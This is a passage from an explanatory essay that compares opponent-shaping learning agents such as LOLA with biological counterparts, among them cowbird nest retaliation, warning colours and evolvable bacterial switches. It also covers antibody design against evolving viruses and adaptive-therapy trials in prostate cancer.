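| | What gets cooperation started | Who has to be present | Where it usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair of LOLA agents** | Shaping an imagined naive learner | One rival, with known or estimated parameters | Close to tit-for-tat |
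| **Learning-aware agents in a pool** | Extorting naive learners | Naive and learning-aware rivals | Cooperation with each other, extortion of naive learners |
| **Agents that adapt during a game** | Extorting each other's adaptation | Varied fixed strategies and other learners | Cooperation with each other |
| **Natural selection, in models** | Chance spread of tit-for-tat or extortion | A population that isn't too small | Win-stay, lose-shift or generous strategies |

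The step from extortion to cooperation looks similar in both processes. In the earlier example, the extortioner that began to forgive earned 0.14 a round from a rival that had been giving it nothing. A rare mutant that forgave in the same way would earn 0.14 a round from each resident extortioner, while the residents would earn nothing from each other. Selection would therefore favour the mutant, just as the gradient favours forgiveness in a learner.

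Learning-aware agents and evolving populations move from defection to extortion differently. A learning-aware agent starts to extort because naive rivals respond within the period that counts towards its score. In a single evolving population, defectors don't change their behaviour in response to an extortioner, so it earns no more than they do and extortion can become common only by luck.

Fast-evolving symbionts do respond to their hosts in time, and selection favoured extortion by the hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation. But those hosts never played against each other, so they faced no selection pressure to move from extortion towards fairness. A species would match the mixed pool only if it used the same behaviour towards fast-adapting partners and towards its own members.

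### Agents that can read each other's decision rule

All of these routes rely on repeated play. Without it, even LOLA agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, got such agents to cooperate without repeated play by letting each one predict how its rival would act towards it.

An agent can then cooperate when it predicts that its rival will cooperate, instead of responding to the rival's last move. This gives the rival the same incentive to cooperate that reciprocity creates in a repeated game, so LOLA's shaping term is no longer zero.

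Two agents that predict each other could get stuck predicting each other's predictions forever. Hutter therefore made each agent ignore its rival at least once in every thousand decisions on average. Suppose both agents cooperate when they ignore the rival and otherwise copy the move they predict. Every chain of predictions eventually reaches a decision that ignores the rival. That decision is to cooperate, and every earlier step in the chain copies it, so both agents cooperate. Against a rival that always defects, the same rule defects 99.9% of the time.

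The agents had to learn such a rule from random starting points. They played one round, updated, and repeated this 1,000 times. The reward was 30 each for mutual cooperation and 10 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 40 and the other agent got 0. LOLA agents cooperated almost every time if the learning rate they assumed for their rival was about three times the true one. They defected like naive learners when the assumed rate was much too low, and cooperated less reliably when it was much too high.

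Without shaping, naive learners defected even though they could predict each other. When Hutter started some of them close to the cooperative rule, their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates. Against a rival that nearly always copies it, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids occasional retaliation. The naive learners therefore responded less to their rivals, which removed the rivals' incentive to cooperate. LOLA agents that started from the same rule kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates.

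Evolving populations have a similar weakness. Unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players because the two behave alike when nobody defects. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators.

Transparency did little for LOLA agents in Chicken. When they assumed a learning rate three times the true one, two of them averaged about 21 points, compared with 20 for naive pairs and the 30 they would have received if both had swerved. Agents that used LOLA's original approximation with a high assumed rate could both end up going straight because each expected the other to swerve, and they then lost 30 points each. Reading a rival's rule can show that it will return cooperation, but it doesn't determine which of two players should give way.

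### Tags, handshakes and kin

Natural selection could favour transparent cooperators if they existed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the replicator equation to a fixed library of programs that can read each other, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and none for mutual defection. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself earns 2 points from each copy and nothing from defectors, which earn nothing from anyone, so it spreads from any starting share without selection needing foresight. In nature, however, organisms can't inspect each other's decision rules.

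Organisms can inspect each other's appearance, which suggests a possible counterpart. The biologist William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible trait, lets them recognize that trait in others, and makes them help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example. If nobody without the gene can grow the beard, carriers would cooperate with strangers even in a single encounter.

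*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) argues that help between carriers of the same gene only looks like cooperation between agents that observe how similar they are. In terms of the gene's spread, there is no prisoner's dilemma. If one carrier gives up 1 unit of reproduction and another gains 3 as a result, the gene gains 2 units overall. Hutter's agents did not benefit from each other's payoffs in this way. Each cooperated because its rival's rule made defecting a bad choice.

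A beard is also easier to fake than a decision rule. A mutant that grows the beard but doesn't help others would still receive help, and only the third condition rules out such a mutant. A program that cooperates with exact copies can't be fooled this way, because a program that behaves differently isn't a copy. Biologists still dispute the extent to which green-beard genes exist in nature.

*Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) describes a form of kin recognition in which one gene produces a tag and another makes its carrier help individuals with a similar tag, so no single gene has to do both. This form may not last either, because of a problem known as Crozier's paradox. Carriers of a common tag find more matches and receive more help, so the tag spreads until nearly everyone has it and it no longer identifies relatives.

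Relatives that live close together can also help each other without recognising anyone. A gene in one full sibling has a 50% chance of being present in the other by descent. If helping gives the sibling a benefit of 3 and the helper loses 1, the gene has an expected gain of 0.5. This again produces cooperation in a single encounter, but through shared genes.

Recognition can also depend on behaviour. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to train three small programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that identifies their own kind. One of these cooperates twice, defects once, and then cooperates with any rival that has done the same. If the rival later defects, the program retaliates, so an impostor gains little.

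Among 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14, those with handshakes resisted invasion best. The third program had no handshake. It was the only one trained with random errors, which can garble an opening sequence, but it also had a simpler design and trained in a smaller population.

The handshake is an imperfect example of what natural selection would produce, because the algorithm scored each program by how often it took over a population that began as half rivals. This rewards a program for the outcome of a long process, as the outer loop does for a shaper. A handshake also takes several rounds, so it can't support cooperation between players that meet only once.

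The closest biological parallels to Hutter's result therefore need either shared genes or repeated meetings. Most arms races are between species, where shared recognition genes are of little use. Once trained, Hutter's agents needed neither shared genes nor a second meeting, and the two members of a pair often settled on noticeably different rules. The strongest candidate so far for an outcome that evolution doesn't match is cooperation in a single encounter between unrelated lineages, with each responding to the other's decision rule.

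## Evolved strategies that influence learning animals or prepare for change

Rivals from different species rarely share genes and cannot read each other's decision rules, but many of them can learn. An animal that learns can change its behaviour within days, so the rival that provoked the change may still be alive to benefit. Selection then acts as an outer loop around the animal's learning, as it did around the adaptation of symbionts inside slow-evolving hosts. A variant can spread because of what a rival learns from it, without any forecasting.

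### Cowbirds that destroy nests

The brown-headed cowbird lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, which raise the chicks. Many of these hosts accept cowbird eggs that look nothing like their own. According to the mafia hypothesis, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1979, parasitic birds may enforce acceptance by destroying the nests of hosts that throw out the parasite's eggs.

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested this on prothonotary warblers in southern Illinois. These warblers accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers simulated rejection by removing the eggs themselves. They mounted nest boxes on greased poles to keep out other predators and controlled cowbird access through the size of the entrance. Both species could fit through a 44 mm hole, but only the warblers could fit through a 32 mm one. Each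 of the 182 nests belonged to a different pair.

| Treatment | Nests | Share that lost most or all of their eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird eggs removed, wide hole | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird eggs laid, wide hole | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird eggs left in place, wide hole | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird eggs removed, hole then narrowed | 16 | 0% |
| Narrow hole from the start | 16 | 0% |

The fourth group shows that the warblers were not simply giving up after the researchers removed an egg, and it suggests that the cowbirds were responsible for the losses. Where cowbirds could still get in, nests that had lost their cowbird eggs produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests that kept them.

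The 20% in the second row suggests that cowbirds also "farm" their hosts by destroying nests they have not used so that the owners start again. Either kind of destruction seems to benefit the cowbirds, since 85% of 20 replacement nests received cowbird eggs, compared with 36% of 81 other nests from the same period.

This is good evidence that cowbirds destroy nests from which cowbird eggs have been removed, but it doesn't show that they teach the warblers anything. The researchers manipulated only one nest per pair, and the warblers would have accepted the next cowbird egg anyway. The gap between 56% and 20% could have a simpler explanation than retaliation. A cowbird knows where it has laid, so it may be more likely to revisit that nest, find no cowbird egg and treat it like any other unused nest.

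### Magpies that stop rejecting eggs

Magpies, which are hosts of the great spotted cuckoo, provide better evidence of learning. Earlier experiments had found that magpies lost more nests to cuckoos if they rejected cuckoo eggs. *Change in host rejection behavior mediated by the predatory behavior* (Soler, 1999) reports that pairs that had rejected an experimental egg and then lost their nest switched to accepting when they laid again, but mainly in areas where cuckoos were common. Pairs did not change where cuckoos were rare or absent. This makes sense if the magpies' response depends on how likely a cuckoo is to come back.

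Retaliation doesn't seem to be widespread, though. *Bullies of the Bird World* (Kuznik, 1997) reported that studies of great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan had not found it. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) looked for it in records of dark-eyed juncos, another cowbird host, at a research station in Virginia. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Retaliation should have made the nests with eggs removed less successful, but they were more successful.

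The junco data are a weaker test than the warbler experiment, because researchers removed eggs when the opportunity arose and did not control which predators could reach the nests. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg produced any young juncos. A threat to destroy the nest gives hosts little reason to accept the egg when accepting it usually leaves them with no young, and Hoover and Robinson had already excluded such hosts from their argument. Cowbirds had also reached the area only in the 1960s.

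### How a learning host can make retaliation pay

Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, modelled what happens when hosts can change their response within a season. Some parasites move on after a host rejects their egg, while others destroy the nest and lay in its replacement. In the team's main example, a host lays five eggs. It loses the equivalent of one egg when a parasite uses its nest, one more if it raises the parasite's chick, and one more if it has to replace the nest. The host's own output is then:

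| Host's behaviour | Parasite moves on | Parasite retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 3 | 3 |
| Rejects, but accepts after losing a nest | 4 | 2 |
| Always rejects | 4 | 0 |

Let $y_A$ be the share of hosts that accept at once and $y_C$ the share that accept only after retaliation. If the two kinds of parasite lay $\beta_N$ and $\beta_M$ eggs a season, the numbers that hosts accept are

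$$\pi_N = \beta_N\,y_A, \qquad \pi_M = \beta_M\,\frac{y_A + y_C}{2 - y_A}$$

where $N$ stands for parasites that move on and $M$ for retaliators. The denominator is the average number of eggs a retaliator lays per host, since it lays a second egg whenever a host rejects the first.

Suppose retaliators lay 18 eggs each, parasites that move on lay 20, and half the hosts accept at once. If the other half always reject, a retaliator has 6 eggs accepted and a parasite that moves on has 10. If the other half learn, the retaliator has 12 accepted and the other parasite still has 10. In this model, retaliators do better only if hosts can learn from retaliation. Abou Chakra and colleagues note that an earlier model produced retaliation even with inflexible hosts, so this result may not hold under other assumptions.

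The mix of strategies in the two populations never stabilizes. Retaliating parasites spread while most hosts reject the first egg. Once retaliators are common, hosts do better by accepting the egg at once. When more than about 68% of hosts accept at once, parasites that don't retaliate leave more offspring, and rejection becomes advantageous again. These cycles resemble those in the game of matching pennies, but they grow wider.

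Retaliation also has to benefit the parasite that carries it out. In a more detailed simulation with 50 parasites and 1,000 hosts, nearly all retaliators came back to lay again in the same host's nest, and parasites that destroyed nests without returning stayed rare. It is still unclear whether retaliators benefit in the field. At least six to eight female cowbirds were laying at Hoover and Robinson's site, and the researchers recorded whether replacement nests received cowbird eggs, but not which female laid them.

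Hoover and Robinson suggest that retaliation may also slow the evolution of rejection in the host species. But selection doesn't favour a cowbird for this effect, because every other cowbird benefits from it too. If all hosts in the model accept at once, a parasite that never retaliates has 20 eggs accepted and a retaliator has 18. Selection can therefore favour a parasite for changing the behaviour of one pair of hosts, but not for influencing how their species evolves.

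*An offer you cannot refuse* (Restif, 2013) models an immune response as rejection and a rise in the pathogen's virulence as retaliation. The retaliation kills both host and pathogen, so the host cannot learn from it, and any restraint has to evolve over generations.

### Does accepting ever pay the host?

Hauber (2014), in *Mafia or Farmer?*, used a different model and concluded that hosts always do better by rejecting the first egg, even when parasites retaliate. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, replied that the retaliating parasites in Hauber's model were no more likely than other parasites to return to the nests they had destroyed. The high rate of parasitism in the warblers' replacement nests supports their objection.

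But their equations suggest that the cost of replacing a nest matters at least as much. If rejecting an egg is free, accepting at once beats waiting for retaliation only when the share of parasitised hosts that face a retaliator is above

$$\frac{c_n}{c_n + c_s}$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of raising the parasite's chick and $c_s$ is the cost of replacing the nest. When these costs are equal, the threshold is one half. When replacing a nest costs nothing, the threshold is 100%, so a host loses nothing by rejecting first. Hauber's model includes no such cost. Hoover and Robinson measured the output of single nests, not whole seasons, so we don't know how much the warblers lost by starting again.

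The 2016 model also includes farmers, which destroy nests before laying in them. Farming didn't lead hosts to accept foreign eggs, because hosts can learn to accept them only if the damage depends on how they treat those eggs, and farmers destroy nests regardless.

The argument also doesn't explain how either behaviour began. Hosts gain from accepting after retaliation only if some parasites already retaliate, and in the 2014 model parasites gain from retaliating only if some hosts already accept after retaliation. Abou Chakra and colleagues suggest that a flexible response might first have evolved for another reason, such as defence against ordinary nest predators.

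Great spotted cuckoos and magpies are the best candidates so far for a biological counterpart to shaping. The magpies adapt between nests within a single season, while the cuckoo's behaviour evolves over generations. The outcome is closer to extortion than to the language-model shaper's near-total exploitation, because a host facing a retaliator still does better by giving in than by refusing. To confirm the match, researchers would need to show that the cuckoo that destroyed a nest is usually the one whose egg the magpies then accept.

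### Warning colours

Many poisonous or foul-tasting insects have bright colours, and birds learn to avoid them after attacking a few. A bird learns within hours or days, while the insects' colours evolve over many generations. Unlike a cowbird's host, the bird benefits from what it learns because it avoids bad meals.

An insect with a warning pattern may die while teaching a bird to avoid it. Suppose a young bird has to attack four insects with a given pattern before it learns to leave them alone. If 1,000 insects in its territory have the pattern, each has a 0.4% chance of being attacked. If only four have it, the bird may attack them all. A common warning pattern therefore protects the insects that have it well, but a new one can be a serious disadvantage even if birds learn it just as easily.

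A new pattern is more likely to spread if the insects that carry it survive attacks and meet the same bird again. It can also spread if close relatives live together, because the insects that benefit from a death are then likely to carry the same gene. In either case, selection can favour a colour for its effect on a predator's learning. This meets the test for the route, but only for predators that learn. The process does not favour a pattern for making later generations of birds easier to teach.

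A similar problem arises when animals teach by punishing. Sabre-tooth blennies are small reef fish that bite scales and mucus off other fish, and some victims chase them. Bshary and Bshary (2012), in *Individual Differences in Foraging Strategies of Parasitic Sabre-Tooth Blennies*, found that being chased affected some blennies' later choice of victims much more than others'. If a blenny responds by avoiding every fish that looks like the one that chased it, look-alikes benefit without chasing. Selection for chasing then depends on how much of the benefit the chaser keeps.

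### Mind-reading and manipulation

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, used the term mind-reading for predicting another animal's behaviour, which is different from teaching a rival. A dog that backs away when another dog bares its teeth is mind-reading in this sense. It doesn't need to understand the other dog, as long as its response fits what has usually followed bared teeth.

Krebs and Dawkins argued that mind-reading leaves an animal open to manipulation. If baring teeth makes rivals retreat, a dog can gain by baring its teeth when it has no intention of biting. In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble summarises their argument that conflicting interests lead to an arms race between manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers, in which signals require more and more resources. Signals can continue to require few resources when interests coincide.

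This arms race requires only short-term prediction. The receiver predicts an act seconds away, and the signaller exploits that prediction. Neither predicts how the other's lineage will evolve. Even a signaller that could foresee receivers becoming more sceptical would gain little by bluffing less, because all signallers face the same receivers.

Mind-reading alone, however sophisticated, is therefore not a counterpart to opponent shaping, but it could be part of one if an animal used it to work out how a partner was learning and changed its own behaviour accordingly. The cowbird's rule is to return to its egg, destroy the nest if the egg has gone and lay again later. A cowbird that follows this rule can alter a host's behaviour without predicting anything.

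### Bacteria that evolved a genetic switch

Another objection is that selection may be less blind than the standard equations imply, because it can also act on how readily a lineage adapts, a capacity biologists call evolvability. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) selected directly for this capacity in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*.

The bacteria had to alternate between two types, one that makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid, and one that doesn't. The researchers started each culture from a single colony, which had to produce the other type by mutation within six days if it was the mat-forming type, or three days if it wasn't. They then used a colony of the new type to start the next culture. A lineage that failed to switch died out, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. The experiment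 had four sets of eight lineages.

In two sets, lineages with mutation rates at least 300 times normal across the whole genome took over. A third set eventually died out. In the fourth, which the researchers followed through 80 switches, one lineage evolved a gene that mutated back and forth between the two types, while mutation rates elsewhere in the genome stayed normal.

The switch depends on a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of the gene. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the sequence changes how they read everything after it. This disables the gene, which makes the cell form mats. Losing the copy restores the gene. Gaining two more also restores it, because the insertion is then 21 letters long, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences are easy to miscopy, so each extra copy makes further changes more likely. With five extra copies, these mutations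 occurred in the gene at more than 10,000 times the original rate. Once lineages began to switch this way, the share that went extinct per switch fell from 26% to 10%.

A follow-up experiment gives the clearest evidence that the researchers had selected for bacteria that could switch again easily. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, used populations a thirtieth of the size and allowed only a day for each switch. Losing the extra copy or gaining more could both produce the type needed for the first switch. Most lineages lost the copy, and all of these died out at the next switch. The survivors came from lineages that had gained copies.

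The experiment works like the two-loop training of a shaper. Mutation and selection within each culture form the inner loop, and the replacement of failed lineages forms the outer loop. But the bacteria became better at changing themselves. Selection did not favor mutations for making a rival adapt in a particular way, so the experiment provides no counterpart to shaping.

An evolved switch between variants comes closer to a counterpart of looking ahead. Disease-causing bacteria have similar switches, which help them persist as a host's immune system adapts to them. Barnett and colleagues argue that repeated infections could produce the selection among lineages needed for such switches to evolve. In that case, the immune system adapts over days or weeks, while the switch evolves over many infections. The switch produces alternatives at a high rate and selection acts on them, without any forecast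 of which variant the immune system will recognise next.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, in *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, presented the results as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. Barnett and colleagues are more cautious in their paper. They note that the bacteria had met the same two conditions repeatedly, which explains how they could seem to anticipate the next one. They also acknowledge that such strict selection among lineages is probably uncommon in nature.

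### Can evolution learn from its past?

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that new formal results connect evolution to learning theory, which explains how a system that improves in small steps can use knowledge from past experience to direct later behaviour. Selection changes organisms and also changes how their genes and development turn random mutations into new traits. Past selection can therefore make some kinds of variation more likely than others, much as training changes how a neural network responds to a new input.

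The usual reply is that such a lineage has learned about recurring conditions, which won't help it forecast a new rival. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for this distinction in self-replicating computer programs. Programs that had evolved a useful bias in the effects of their mutations adapted quickly to environments their ancestors had met. In entirely new environments, a higher mutation rate helped instead.

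A switch that evolved for a familiar change might also help indirectly against an unfamiliar one. In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, when bacteria lost their mats by changing the number of repeats, 21% of the switches came with a second mutation elsewhere in the genome, compared with 6% of other switches. Some of these extra mutations improved growth, apparently because lineages that switched early had more time to adapt to other things. It is also hard to predict when evolvability will improve, since the simulations in *The variability of evolvability* gave quite different results on different fitness landscapes.

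Like evolution, shapers trained by trial and error rely on the past, so they too may fail against a new kind of rival. LOLA can respond to a rival it has never met, but only because its designers gave it a formula for how rivals learn.

What a lineage can learn depends on which experiences recur and affect its survival. Barnett and colleagues' bacteria repeatedly had to change type, so they evolved to do it quickly. Selection could in principle also favour lineages that influence their rivals well, if each lineage repeatedly met its own fresh rivals, as trained shapers do. The argument that evolution can learn is therefore compatible with evolved shaping, but it doesn't show that lineages in real arms races meet rivals in this way.

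### Foresight in the organism

Selection can also produce organisms that have foresight. *Foresight in a Game of Leadership* (Perry and Gavrilets, 2020) models a leader who inspects a subordinate's work and can punish the subordinate for failing to contribute to a shared good. Individuals in the model consider future payoffs and how others in their group will respond to what they do. In many other evolutionary models, individuals change strategy by random mutation, by copying others or by choosing the strategy with the highest immediate payoff.

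As a simplified example, suppose the leader loses 1 point by inspecting now, but the inspection leads the subordinate to do work worth 3 points to the leader in the next round. A leader who considers only the present round won't inspect. One who gives the next round a weight of $\omega$ expects to gain $3\omega - 1$, so inspecting is worthwhile if $\omega$ is above one third.

This is close to opponent shaping, because the leader chooses an action for its effect on what the subordinate does next. The subordinate adapts between rounds, and the leader can revise a plan just as quickly, without waiting for selection. The model includes foresight as a built-in rule for changing strategy, so it shows what foresight can do for individuals that have it, but not whether selection would produce it. The earlier model of the centipede game is better evidence on that question, because limited reasoning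 about others flourished under selection in that model. But that reasoning was about a partner's next moves, not how the partner would learn.

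## Steering evolving pathogens and tumours on purpose

People who design drugs or treat patients can predict how a pathogen or tumour will evolve in response to a treatment, and choose the treatment with that in mind. Viruses and tumours can't anticipate the treatment. Researchers have tested this use of foresight in simulations of antibodies and viruses and, with much simpler plans, in men with prostate cancer.

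### An antibody for the virus and its descendants

Antibodies are immune proteins that attach to pathogens, and companies can also design them as drugs. Designers usually target the current strain of a virus, but the virus may then evolve until the antibody no longer attaches to it. In *ADIOS*, Towers, Kalisz and colleagues (2025) used opponent shaping to look for antibodies that keep working longer.

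In their game, the virus $v$ and the antibody $a$ are strings of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. If $B$ is the strength with which two molecules bind, the antibody's payoff is

$$R_a(v,a) = B(v,a) - B(h,a) - B(v,c)$$

where $h$ is a human protein that the antibody should avoid and $c$ is the molecule on human cells that the virus attaches to. The virus's payoff is $-R_a$. An antibody that sticks to everything scores badly because it also binds to $h$, and a virus that sticks to nothing scores badly because it can't infect cells.

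The virus evolves in the inner loop while the antibody stays the same. At each step, the program makes 15 copies of the current virus, with one mutation per copy on average, and picks one to continue. It is more likely to pick copies with higher payoffs.

The outer loop is a genetic algorithm. It compares the current antibody with 39 copies that each have one mutation, and keeps whichever has the highest average payoff over the virus's escape:

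$$F^H(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{i=0}^{H} R_a(v_i, a)\right]$$

Here $v_i$ is the virus after $i$ steps and $H$ is the horizon. The program estimates this score from five simulated escapes per candidate and repeats the comparison 30 times, starting from a random antibody. It never calculates a derivative of the virus's evolution.

When the horizon $H$ is zero, only the original virus counts, and the same algorithm produces a short-sighted antibody. Mutation and selection therefore produce both kinds of antibody, and only the horizon differs. Earlier experiments had suggested that the horizon was decisive for a search by trial and error.

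Most of the experiments used a protein from the dengue virus. Antibodies with a horizon of 100 did worse than short-sighted ones at first, about equally well after roughly 10 escape steps, and better after that. Over the full 100 steps, no short-sighted antibody beat any of the top 10% of long-horizon ones. The better choice would depend on how far the virus evolves while the antibody is in use.

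A long horizon also requires a lot of computing. With these settings, designing one antibody requires simulating about 9 million virus copies with a horizon of 100, compared with 1.8 million with a horizon of 20. The shorter horizon did nearly as well after the same number of rounds and far better for the same amount of computing.

Long-horizon antibodies also beat short-sighted ones against proteins from the West Nile, influenza and MERS viruses and the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. For West Nile and MERS, a horizon of 20 worked better than 100, which Towers and colleagues say is because the longer search had not finished.

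### Withstanding new variants or changing them

An antibody could do well over 100 steps because it still binds to whatever variants arise, or because it causes weaker variants to arise. LOLA's formula can't separate these effects here, because its look-ahead and shaping terms are identical in a game of pure conflict. To separate them, Towers and colleagues let viruses evolve for 100 steps against antibodies of each horizon, then scored every group of antibodies against every group of viruses.

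Viruses that had evolved against the horizon-100 antibodies were easier targets for every group of antibodies, including the short-sighted ones, which had played no part in their evolution. This is good evidence of shaping within the simulation. It doesn't show exactly how the viruses had become weaker, because a virus that binds less well to human cells also raises every antibody's score. A separate analysis of the points of contact suggests that binding to antibodies did change. The long-horizon antibodies made it harder for the virus to move its strongly binding amino acids out of contact.

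Antibodies with horizons of 5 and 10 scored slightly higher against these weakened viruses than the horizon-100 antibodies. The long-horizon antibodies seem to give up some binding strength to weaken the virus, and other antibodies can benefit without giving up anything. Natural selection would favour those other antibodies, but a designer could give a patient both kinds, as Towers and colleagues suggest.

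They repeated the test with a second, short-sighted antibody present throughout the virus's evolution, and averaged the virus's payoff over the two antibodies. The shaping effect was smaller but still clear. This result matters because a real virus usually faces several treatments and immune responses at once.

Towers and colleagues call this a toy simulation and don't expect it to produce better drugs. The simulator adds up energies between neighbouring pairs of amino acids and assumes that the viral protein keeps its shape as it mutates. Only one viral protein and one stretch of the antibody can change. Just one virus survives each step, so there is no varied population from which a resistant type could spread.

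To check whether the dengue results depended on small errors in the model, they designed antibodies in a fast version of the simulator and tested them in a more accurate one. The advantage remained, but both versions share the assumptions above.

### The doctor as leader

*Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (Staňková, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes cancer treatment as a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game. The doctor moves first by giving a drug, and the tumour then adapts to it. Only the doctor can plan for treatments that haven't been given yet.

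They argue that standard treatment of metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) wastes both advantages. Doctors typically give the highest tolerable dose until the tumour grows again, and only then change the treatment. While the dose stays the same, cells that adapt to the current treatment are also adapting to later treatment, so the tumour does as well as if it could see ahead. A well-chosen fixed strategy can steer a rival that adapts, as it does for extortioners and slow-evolving hosts, but a poor one does not.

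Stein, Salvioli and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, put the argument into equations. Let $m$ be the dose, $u$ the tumour's resistance, $x$ its size and $Q$ the patient's quality of life. For each dose, the tumour evolves to a resistance $u^*(m)$ and settles at a size $x^*(m,u)$. A doctor who allows for changes in the tumour's size, but treats its resistance as fixed, stops adjusting the dose when

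$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x}\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial m} = 0$$

For a doctor who also anticipates evolution, the left-hand side gains another term:

$$\frac{du^*}{dm}\left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x}\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial u}\right)$$

This term, which multiplies the dose's effect on the tumour's adaptation by that adaptation's effect on the patient, closely resembles LOLA's shaping term. However, it includes the tumour's whole response rather than one step of the rival's learning, as in LOLA.

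In a simplified example, resistance $u$ always evolves to equal the dose $m$, and the patient's payoff is $m(1-u) - m^2/2$. The first term is the drug's benefit, which resistance reduces, and the second is the harm from side effects.

| What the doctor does | Dose | Resistance | Patient's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the maximum dose | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Treats resistance as fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
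| Anticipates resistance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Most of the gain here comes from giving up the maximum dose, and anticipating evolution adds a little more. The numbers are invented, but Stein and colleagues found the same ranking in a more detailed model of a tumour. The maximum dose led to progression, while both other approaches kept the tumour stable. The doctor who anticipated evolution used a lower dose and caused less resistance.

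They also proved that anticipating evolution sometimes gives no benefit. This happens when the dose doesn't affect which resistance evolves. It also happens when the doctor cares only about the dose and the tumour's size, and the cells' growth depends on how many cells there are but not on how resistant the others are. In this second case, selection has already made the tumour as large as it can be at that dose, so a small change in resistance hardly affects its size and the extra term becomes zero. These results assume a constant dose and a tumour that has reached a steady state, so they don't cover treatments that work through timing.

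### Pausing a drug that still works

Adaptive therapy works through timing. A continuous high dose kills drug-sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones without competition. According to *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*, by West, Kim and colleagues, adaptive therapy instead keeps the tumour fairly large so that sensitive cells continue to compete with resistant ones.

The first trial began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues published its early results in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (2017). The men had metastatic prostate cancer that kept growing despite treatment that lowered their testosterone. They took abiraterone, which blocks an enzyme that tumours use to make their own testosterone. Doctors followed each tumour by measuring PSA, a blood protein that roughly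 tracks the number of cancer cells. They stopped the drug once PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports the final results. The comparison group took abiraterone continuously at the same hospital over the same period.

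| | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
| Still in treatment without progression | 4 | 0 |

The men in the adaptive group spent an average of 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. The four who were still cycling on and off it had done so for 53 to 70 months.

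The rule that the doctors followed doesn't forecast anything, since it depends only on the current PSA level. The foresight went into choosing the rule, with the help of a model of competing cells. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used to analyse the results, the number of resistant cells $x_R$ changes as

$$\frac{dx_R}{dt} = \rho\,x_R\left(1 - \frac{x_R + \alpha x_S}{K}\right)$$

where $x_S$ is the number of sensitive cells, $\rho$ is a growth rate and $K$ is the largest number of cells the tumour can support. The competition ratio $\alpha$ is how strongly a sensitive cell holds back the resistant population, compared with another resistant cell.

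Resistant cells decline when $x_R + \alpha x_S$ is greater than $K$. While they are rare, this happens once sensitive cells fill more than $1/\alpha$ of the available room, which is half when $\alpha$ is 2 and a sixth when $\alpha$ is 6. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, sensitive cells can't make the resistant ones decline even by filling all of the room.

Before the trial, the team assumed a ratio of about 2, and their simulations predicted that the treatment would fail after 2 to 20 cycles. Fitting the model to the patients' PSA records gave a ratio of about 6, at which three or four well-timed cycles nearly eliminate the resistant cells. The true ratio was apparently three times what the team had assumed, which favoured the patients. With a ratio of 0.8, the simulated therapy failed.

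Most of the men's cancers progressed anyway, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to pausing the drug too late. The protocol required a scan to confirm each response, and scans were three months apart, so some men stayed on the drug after their PSA had fallen below 10% of its original level. In the model, the drug reduces the room for sensitive cells to a tenth of $K$. Even with a ratio of 6, that leaves too few sensitive cells to stop the resistant ones from growing. In the simulations, restarting the drug late did little harm, and pausing it after a fall of only 20% worked better than waiting for 50%.

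### Doubts about the comparison

Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised the early report on 11 patients. The report gave no details of blood measurements that help predict how men do on abiraterone, so the adaptive group might have been healthier to begin with. It also compared these men with patients in a large earlier trial, but only the adaptive trial had required an early 50% fall in PSA for entry. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous dosing until a randomised trial had tested adaptive dosing.

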